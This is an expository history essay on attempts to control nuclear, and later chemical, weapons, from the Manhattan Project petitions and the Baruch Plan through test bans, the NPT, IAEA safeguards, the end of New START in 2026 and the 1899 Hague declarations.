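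### Protests inside the Manhattan Project

Fear of a German bomb had brought many scientists into the American and British projects. Otto Frisch, who with Rudolf Peierls wrote the memorandum that started the British project, later said he had pursued the idea because there was a war on and some German had very probably thought of it too. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no bomb, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos for that reason. By then the project, which had employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June, was close to producing a weapon.

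Scientists had little say in what would happen to the atomic bomb. Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small political committee in 1941, and his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy. Ord thinks this was a serious mistake, because the scientists were thinking harder about the consequences than the politicians were.

In June 1945 a group at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. The group argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, because the basic science was widely known and other countries had uranium. They argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives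 of other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

The committee advising on the bomb's use asked its scientific panel to look for a demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender. The panel, which included Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, reluctantly reported that it could find none.

On 17 July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to Harry Truman, who had become president in April. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms, and to weigh the danger of an arms race before deciding. Truman never saw the petition. Ord says it went through James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who opposed it. The more usual account is that it went through army channels, where General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, held it until August. Groves later took action against Szilard and fired many of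 the signatories.

The protesters failed partly because there was a strong argument for using the bomb: it might end the war without an invasion that could kill far more people. There were also weaker arguments. According to Szilard, Byrnes had told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Some officials also wanted to impress the Soviet Union. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. But within a few months the Franck Report's case for an international agreement had wide support, including inside the government.

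### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

Bohr had made a similar case in 1944, when he urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and to begin talks on controlling it. Churchill rejected the idea outright. Ord believes that Bohr had convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that he had little effect except to make the president wonder whether he was a security risk. That September, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to a memorandum that rejected Bohr's proposal and called for inquiries into his activities, which supports Zaidi and Dafoe's account.

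Such ideas became respectable after Hiroshima, because people expected the next major war to destroy whole cities and had just lived through one that normal diplomacy had failed to prevent. In January 1946 the new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control. The State Department assigned the American proposal to a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Oppenheimer was the leading scientist on the board.

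The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and explosive for bombs, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge how its owners intended to use the product. The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run every dangerous activity. It would mine and refine uranium, operate the plants that produced bomb material and research explosives. Countries could still do other research and run power stations under licence, with fuel from the authority.

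This was an ingenious answer to the problem of distinguishability. Since only the authority would be allowed to operate uranium mines and enrichment plants, anyone else found operating one would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If the system collapsed, each major power could seize the plants on its own soil, but none would have a decisive head start, and all would have some warning before anyone had a bomb.

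According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment. The United States would hand over its plants and materials in stages, and would not stop its own atomic work before the authority existed.

The plan had technical weaknesses. It relied heavily on "denaturing" the fuel for national power stations, which meant mixing in another form of the same element to make the fuel useless in bombs. The consultants admitted that someone could reverse the process with enough effort, but they were still too optimistic, and other scientists soon said so publicly. The plan also left open whether the existing American bombs would be destroyed or given to the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect this was deliberate, because supporters of international control disagreed about it.

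### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's proposal. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". His plan was revolutionary, as Williams (2005) says, but he had changed the Acheson–Lilienthal version in ways that made it harder for Moscow to accept.

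Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto on atomic matters, so the Soviet Union could not block action against itself. His plan returned mining and refining to private industry, under licence or inspection. It would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans gave up anything comparable.

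Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected to this order of events. He pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to disclose information about both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal on 19 June. It reversed the sequence by first banning atomic weapons outright and requiring states to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States, the only country with any bombs, would have had to disarm first and trust the others to obey. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt Moscow expected anyone to accept this.

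Much of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered less than either side claimed. As Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all argued, a vote would not restrain a great power that broke the treaty. The other signatories would have to decide whether to go to war, and they did not need the Security Council's permission to do so. But Baruch had emphasized the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

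The commission voted at the end of December 1946. Ten members supported Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so the abstentions effectively ended its chances. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

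The House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee's study *The Baruch Plan* opens by saying that the plan failed and an arms race followed. The race had already begun, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union paused its atomic programme during the negotiations. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and, counting hydrogen bombs, more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Why international control failed

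Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues believe the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The plan's text strongly supports this view. The Americans would have kept their bombs through the early stages and could have walked away after learning where Soviet uranium was. Even if they had completed every stage, their scientists would still have known how to build a bomb.

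This explains why Moscow turned down Baruch's version, but Zaidi and Dafoe think a fairer version would probably have failed too. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each sufficient, or nearly so.

One of those causes, the conflict over inspection, would have affected any plan. The Americans needed to see a great deal of the Soviet Union to be sure that nobody was building bombs in secret. Stalin saw foreign inspectors with that much access as a military threat, since what they learned about Soviet weaknesses could help an attacker. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington was therefore likely to be too intrusive for Moscow. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan had the same problem. International ownership would have made violations easier to recognise, but someone would still have had to search for hidden mines and factories.

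Stalin seems to have made up his mind anyway, and after August 1945 he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb. He did not appear to fear an arms race, and he expected to catch up or to compensate with larger conventional forces. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb. He was hardly a neutral witness, but he had more reason to keep blaming the Americans than to say this.

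American support was also weaker than it looked. Many officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and some thought it gave them an advantage in every other negotiation. They also overestimated how long they would have it to themselves. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Bush and James Conant, both senior science advisers, had warned in September 1944 that a rival could catch up within four years. They were about right, but few policymakers planned on that basis. A January 1946 military plan assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven.

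Zaidi and Dafoe do not think that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have changed the result. They suggest that it might have taken much larger differences, such as Stalin's death in 1945, a less expansionist Soviet Union or two powers of roughly equal strength. They also admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The episode is still evidence that a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon can seriously discuss giving it up. But the United States risked little by discussing this as long as its proposal required the Soviet Union to take the first risks.

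### The hydrogen bomb debate of 1949

The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American officials and revived interest in a far more powerful weapon. A hydrogen bomb, or "Super", uses the heat of an atomic bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse. An atomic bomb has a size limit, because too much fissile material in one place starts to react too early. Fusion fuel does not go off by itself, so in principle a designer could keep adding more. Teller and other scientists had studied the idea since 1942, but nobody knew how to make it work.

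The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the weapons programme (separate from the UN commission), asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. Oppenheimer chaired this group of scientists and engineers. The eight members who met in Washington at the end of October all advised against an all-out effort to build the Super. It would use up reactor capacity needed for plutonium, and they could see no military use for it that would not involve killing civilians on an enormous scale. They still wanted more fissile material and more atomic bombs for battlefield use, and they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a Super within five years.

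They disagreed about how firm the refusal should be. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that a Super "should never be produced". They argued that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that by declining to build one the United States could set an example and put some limit on the destructiveness of war. They also argued that an American Super would not deter the Russians from building their own, and that if the Russians did, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

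Fermi and I. I. Rabi signed a separate opinion. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", stronger language than the majority had used, but they tied their refusal to a diplomatic offer. They wanted the president to say publicly that starting such a programme was wrong and to invite other nations to pledge not to develop the weapon either. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test even without inspectors. Their proposal avoided much of the difficulty of the Baruch Plan, since nobody would have had to enter the Soviet Union to learn that the pledge had been broken.

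The Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The three included Lilienthal, its chairman, and Henry Smyth, who had written the 1945 official history of the atomic bomb project.

Lewis Strauss, one of the other two commissioners, urged Truman to build the Super. He expected the Soviet Union to build it whatever the Americans did, and he doubted that moral arguments would influence the Soviet government. Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence also lobbied for the weapon, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who led the congressional committee on atomic energy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have such a weapon. They also saw little sense in calling one weapon more immoral than another, because they considered war itself immoral. Acheson, now secretary of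 state, had endorsed the 1946 plan, but he could not see how setting an example would persuade an adversary as suspicious as Stalin to disarm.

Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defence, Louis Johnson, for a recommendation on the hydrogen bomb, and they met him on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal began to explain his serious doubts. By one participant's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and said he therefore had no choice. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. That day he announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. A few days later, the public learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for Moscow. In March, Truman approved preparations for production.

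Unlike Szilard's petition, the committee's advice reached the president. He rejected it because following it meant accepting a risk he could explain to almost nobody, about five months after the Soviet test had shown how badly his government could misjudge Moscow. The advisers could answer the military objection by pointing to the stockpile of atomic bombs, but this did little to ease the fear that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb first.

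### The tests, and whether Moscow would have held back

Truman had committed the country to a weapon that did not yet have a workable design. Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's original idea would probably fail. Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design. Oppenheimer admired it as engineering and stopped opposing the work.

In 1952 Bush, who was serving with Oppenheimer on a State Department panel on disarmament, made one more attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb. He urged the government to postpone the first full test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither side would hold one. As Fermi and Rabi had pointed out, such an agreement could largely be checked from a distance. The government went ahead with the test on 1 November at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was equivalent to about ten million tons of TNT, several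 hundred times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The device weighed tens of tons and no aircraft could have delivered it, but the test proved that the design worked.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953, although most of its power came from fission. Its first true hydrogen bomb followed in November 1955. By then the Americans had tested weapons that aircraft could carry. In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, the designers expected about five megatons and got roughly three times that, because a form of lithium they had thought inert also contributed to the reaction. The larger explosion spread fallout over a much wider area than planned. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968.

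The Soviet Union would probably not have held back if the United States had decided against building the hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists were already studying hydrogen weapons before Truman approved the American programme in 1950. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who later became a dissident, joined that work in 1948 and produced his first important design the same year. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin's government would have seen an American refusal as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed ahead in both cases.

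That is the best single piece of testimony on the question, and it is hard to dispute when applied to the majority's advice, since an unexplained American example would probably not have stopped Stalin. It is less decisive against a ban on tests. A government in the 1950s could hide calculations on paper, but it would have struggled to hide a multi-megaton explosion and could not have relied on an untested hydrogen bomb. Stalin also died in March 1953, before either Soviet test, and his successors might have judged an offer to ban tests differently.

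Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a mutual ban on the hydrogen bomb, because the United States never proposed one before its own test. Herbert York, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore in the 1950s, later argued that the United States would have taken little risk by following its advisers' recommendation not to develop the bomb. He pointed out that it had a large lead in atomic bombs and could have resumed work if the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb. Two weeks after the Enewetak explosion, the United States tested a pure fission bomb with the force of about 500,000 tons of TNT, enough to destroy most cities.

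## Nuclear test bans and non-proliferation since 1958

### The moratorium of 1958–1961

In 1952 Vannevar Bush privately urged the US government to seek a ban on nuclear testing. The idea became a popular cause after the Castle Bravo explosion in 1954. Fallout from Bravo reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, outside the official danger zone. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and one died that autumn. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement". Scientists also began to find strontium-90 in milk and later in children's teeth. This radioactive fission product builds up in bone because the body treats it like calcium. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling presented the UN with a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists.

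In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks, and Britain made the same offer for its own. All three countries hurried to test as much as they could before the talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The United States carried out 77 tests that year, more than twice as many as in any earlier year. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped as well.

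The pause held for almost three years, although it rested on a separate promise from each government, with no signed agreement, inspectors or agreed end. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government said it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. It tested dozens of weapons that autumn, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever.

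The Soviet Union must have been preparing for months while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. In March of that year, Kennedy told Americans that he would not accept another unpoliced moratorium. He argued that good scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen, and that a large laboratory could not be kept on standby in case another country broke its promise.

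This is a serious objection to an open-ended pause, because the side that plans to break it can choose when to do so. But American weapons design and production continued during the moratorium. Los Alamos carried out about 35 experiments that released tiny amounts of fission energy, far too little for anyone abroad to detect. The American stockpile grew from about 7,000 warheads in 1958 to about 22,000 in 1961. The moratorium lasted longer than the single year Eisenhower had offered, but it stopped only full-scale tests.

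### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The Geneva talks had aimed to ban all tests, but they stalled over how to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. Both send waves through the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the first movement at every seismic station should be upward. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the first movement is up at some stations and down at others. When the event is small, background noise can hide that first movement.

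In the summer of 1958 experts from both sides had agreed that some 160 to 170 land stations could identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more. (The Hiroshima bomb was about fifteen kilotons.) Inspectors would visit the sites of doubtful events. New American data soon suggested that the experts had been too optimistic. In 1959 American physicists also worked out that a country might cheat by "decoupling" a test, or setting off the bomb in a large cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. They calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 1966 experiment in a Mississippi salt cavity weakened it by a factor of about 70.

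The two sides therefore argued about inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered up to three. They also had not agreed how large an area inspectors could search or who would choose the sites, so the gap was wider than the difference in numbers. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suspected that the inspectors would be spies, much as Stalin had in 1946. Many American senators doubted that even seven inspections a year would catch a determined cheat.

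Tests elsewhere were much easier to detect from outside. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris from an explosion in the air, underwater microphones could pick up one at sea, and the United States was about to launch satellites to detect explosions in space. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 both leaders wanted an agreement, so they settled for a ban they could check without entering each other's territory. American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on the text in Moscow in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and did not provide for inspections.

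The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 greatly reduced fallout. The average person's radiation dose from fallout peaked that year, at about a twentieth of the natural background, and then fell steeply. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but on a much smaller scale than the superpowers had.

The treaty did not reduce the number of tests. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after it, nearly all of them underground. This was partly because the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had made vigorous underground testing a condition of their support for ratification. The public had mainly feared the fallout, and pressure for a complete ban fell once there was less of it.

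A complete ban came in 1996 with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). It has not entered into force because it still lacks ratification by nine required states, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a bomb since 1998. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the treaty, which followed more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, one of the most successful non-proliferation agreements of the nuclear age. By then, stopping was easier for the older nuclear powers because they could maintain their weapons using decades of test data and increasingly powerful computers. The ban restricts newcomers more because they have no such data.

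### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

At a press conference in March 1963, Kennedy said a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. A test ban might slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but it would not forbid new states from having them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which did forbid this, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. These five promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else make them. Every other member promises not to acquire them and accepts inspections. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and all of them, including the five, agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.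 The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and no limit on the number of warheads. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Almost every country accepted these terms, even though they are unequal. SWP (2026), a research institute in Berlin, explains that states without nuclear weapons give them up because they expect their peers to do the same, so that none falls far behind. Most countries worry more about a neighbour getting the bomb than about American or Russian arsenals. If two neighbours have both joined the treaty and somebody checks that they comply, neither has as much reason to build a bomb out of fear that the other will.

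### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The IAEA, which is older than the treaty, checks compliance. Eisenhower proposed the agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and it began work in 1957. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by a historian of the agency, points out that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to build the first international nuclear authority, and that the governments involved were also competing for leadership of the field.

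Inspectors work much like auditors. Each member without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material, and each plant keeps records of what it holds. The operator periodically takes an inventory. Inspectors start with the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the inventory. They call any difference "material unaccounted for". They also weigh and sample the material themselves, and use seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it between visits.

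The agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least a fifth of the atoms are the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of metal enriched to 90 per cent. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. A state with everything else ready could turn separated plutonium into a weapon within weeks, so the agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity within about a month.

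The method works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count. It is weaker at plants that handle material as liquids and powders, which have to be measured, because no measurement is exact. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its figures could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if none had been stolen. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai plant had accumulated a shortfall of 206 kilograms over about 25 years. It later recalculated the shortfall as 59 kilograms, and nobody has found evidence of theft. Cameras, seals and more frequent checks make undetected theft less likely but cannot rule it out.

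Inspectors can also account only for material they know about. Iraq had joined the NPT and let the agency inspect its declared sites, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been secretly enriching uranium. In 1997 the agency introduced an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it.

The NPT requires inspectors to judge a plant's purpose, a task the Acheson–Lilienthal plan had tried to avoid. A member may lawfully enrich uranium for power stations under International Atomic Energy Agency monitoring, acquire most of the skill it needs for a bomb, and then withdraw from the treaty.

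### How much credit the treaty deserves

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), which counted eight at the time, compared that number with Kennedy's prediction and gave the NPT "more than a little credit" for the lower total. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2024), who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, made the same comparison and concluded that non-proliferation policy works when governments give it priority.

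Kennedy's number is a poor baseline. He was describing a possibility while seeking support for a test ban. In a 1960 election debate, he had said that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have a nuclear capacity by 1964. Only five had tested a bomb by the end of 1964, and the NPT did not yet exist. Officials in the early 1960s seem to have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb badly enough to pay for one, so treaties probably do not explain the whole gap between 25 and nine.

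An essay on AI and the nuclear order, published in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, reviews the countries whose nuclear weapons programmes ended and gives other reasons for most of them. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under heavy American pressure, which combined promises of protection and market access with threats to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course after returning to democracy, when they began to cooperate with each other. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, and Libya yielded to years of American and British pressure.

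Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws a similar conclusion more bluntly, and uses it to argue that a treaty would not restrain AI either. It says American power did far more than the NPT to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because most US allies relied on the United States to defend them and stopped short of building a bomb. An essay published by the CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, is much more favorable to the treaty but also argues that it depends on that protection. It warns that if allies lose faith in American guarantees, they will be the ones rushing to build weapons.

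South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It built six bombs in secret and dismantled them as apartheid was ending, when its foreign and domestic priorities had changed. It joined the NPT in 1991, after the bombs had been dismantled, so the treaty did not force it to disarm. Membership did give it a way to prove that it had disarmed. IAEA inspectors went through years of production records to check whether the enriched uranium it declared matched what its plants could have made.

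As sceptics argue, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was probably rarely the main reason a government stopped pursuing nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil joined only in 1995 and 1998, several years after they had opened their plants to each other's inspectors. But the other causes were partly tied to the treaty. South Korea ratified it in 1975, while the United States was pressing it to drop a plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. Ratification was part of what South Korea's allies wanted, and it gave them a written promise they could hold the country to. A government deciding whether to build a bomb could also count on its neighbours' commitments under the treaty, which made going without one less risky.

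Military force has a weaker record than Minval's summary implies. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved to a larger and better hidden effort to enrich uranium. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Israel had a clearer success in 2007, when it destroyed Syria's reactor.

Critics and supporters also count the treaty's failures differently. Free Beacon says four countries have acquired the bomb since the treaty was ratified. According to an essay excerpted by Bunk, a history website, Israel had secretly built one in 1967, before the treaty opened for signature. India tested one in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea followed. GZERO Media reports that none of the four had signed the treaty, but North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear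 Proliferation* treats North Korea as the only state to have built a bomb in violation of the treaty.

One violator among about 190 members is an impressive record, but it somewhat overstates the NPT's success because India, Pakistan and Israel, the countries most determined to have a bomb, never joined. Several members, including Iraq and Libya, tried to build one in secret, and it took more than inspections to stop them. Bunk's essay compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier", which seems fair. A signal can still be very useful when most states would rather not build a bomb and mainly want to know that their neighbours won't either. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist whom GZERO quotes, notes that more countries have started weapons programmes and stopped them than have nuclear weapons today.

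The bomb has therefore spread slowly for more than half a century. It is less clear what treaties contributed to the absence of nuclear attacks in war since 1945, because the NPT does not forbid the use of nuclear weapons. Minval's essay credits much of the record to luck, and its account of the Cuban missile crisis strongly supports that view. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo, and American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were already there.

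### The end of New START

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union began signing agreements to limit their own arsenals. The Quincy Institute describes these agreements as generally narrow, covering one type of weapon or delivery system, but with strong verification. The world's stockpile fell from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figure cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The end of the Cold War caused much of this decline, and neither side ever stopped improving its weapons.

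New START, signed in 2010, was the last of these treaties. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (long-range weapons ready for use) on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) describes its decline. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, saying he could not admit American inspectors while NATO sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

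Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did too, but Trump turned him down. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, defended the decision in a speech quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). He said a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", because it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. Experts expect China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each, and China has long cited that gap as its reason for staying out of arms control talks. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August.

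The NPT's members met in New York in April and May for the review they hold about every five years. It ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran clashed throughout. American and Israeli air strikes on Iran had begun on 28 February, with the stated aim of preventing it from getting a nuclear bomb. Iran, a member of the treaty, has enriched uranium to near weapons grade and has not let IAEA inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. According to Geo News, by the last day negotiators had deleted from the draft a call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START, and any expression of concern about North Korea.

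Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on a single regional dispute, as in 2015 and 2022, and thinks the conferences should not focus on such disputes. A failed conference doesn't change any member's obligations, so the damage may be limited. The war could matter more. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists traces the trouble to 2018, when Trump left the agreement that had capped Iran's enrichment, and discusses whether more countries, including American allies, will now want their own weapons. Nye noted in 2024 that some governments already wondered whether Russia would have invaded Ukraine if Ukraine had kept the Soviet weapons on its soil.

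On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of its kind. They agreed to hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement, but notes that Xi Jinping left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate. The association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "useful but woefully insufficient" and says no negotiations are under way in any format.

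The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches. A more ambitious step would be for the United States, Russia and China to voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could accept this without giving anything up, since it would probably stay under 700 even with every launcher loaded. The paper warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification.

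### The dispute over small tests

The argument about small underground explosions has also returned. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that his meaning was unclear, because that department does not test nuclear weapons and the order might have referred to missiles. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992. In 2026 it accused China of carrying out a very small one at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China denies this, and the Arms Control Association says the available seismic data are inconclusive. The United States has made similar accusations against Russia.

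The CTBT's monitoring network, with more than 300 stations, performs better than its designers expected. According to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), it can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT, a tenth of the size that the experts of 1958 hoped to identify. A much smaller explosion, or one decoupled in a cavity, could still go undetected. The treaty allows on-site inspections to settle such doubts, but only once it is in force.

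On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, which maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the experiment imitated the kind of muffled explosion that China is alleged to have hidden. American and Chinese officials have also been meeting quietly at conferences in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. Kommersant, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, says the Americans have proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments as a check, which would be less intrusive than the visits Khrushchev refused.

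## Poison gas and biological weapons

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons forbid these weapons to every member, whereas the nuclear treaties let five states keep their bombs. Governments began with a much weaker promise about gas, which they made before any army had gas shells.

### The Hague declarations of 1899

In July 1899 a peace conference at The Hague adopted three declarations on weapons, which Putney summarises in *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*. One was a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. The other two, which had no end date, banned bullets that expand or flatten in the body and projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas.

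Price and Tannenwald report in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the gas declaration largely because they did not expect it to matter. It bound its members only in wars among themselves and stopped applying if a non-member joined the fighting, according to the text in ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. The United States never signed. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, could not see why choking soldiers was worse than torpedoing a ship at night and drowning its crew.

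The ban collapsed on 22 April 1915 near Ypres in Belgium, when German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. The declaration covered only projectiles, so Germany could claim that releasing gas from cylinders complied with its wording. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. Britain used chlorine in September, and both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. By the usual estimates, gas injured more than a million soldiers during the war and killed about 90,000.

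The balloon ban lapsed after its five years. A second conference renewed it in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia did not join, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya. Armies still mostly obey the ban on expanding bullets, although many police forces use such bullets. Armies give up little by obeying it, because an ordinary rifle bullet will usually put a soldier out of action anyway.

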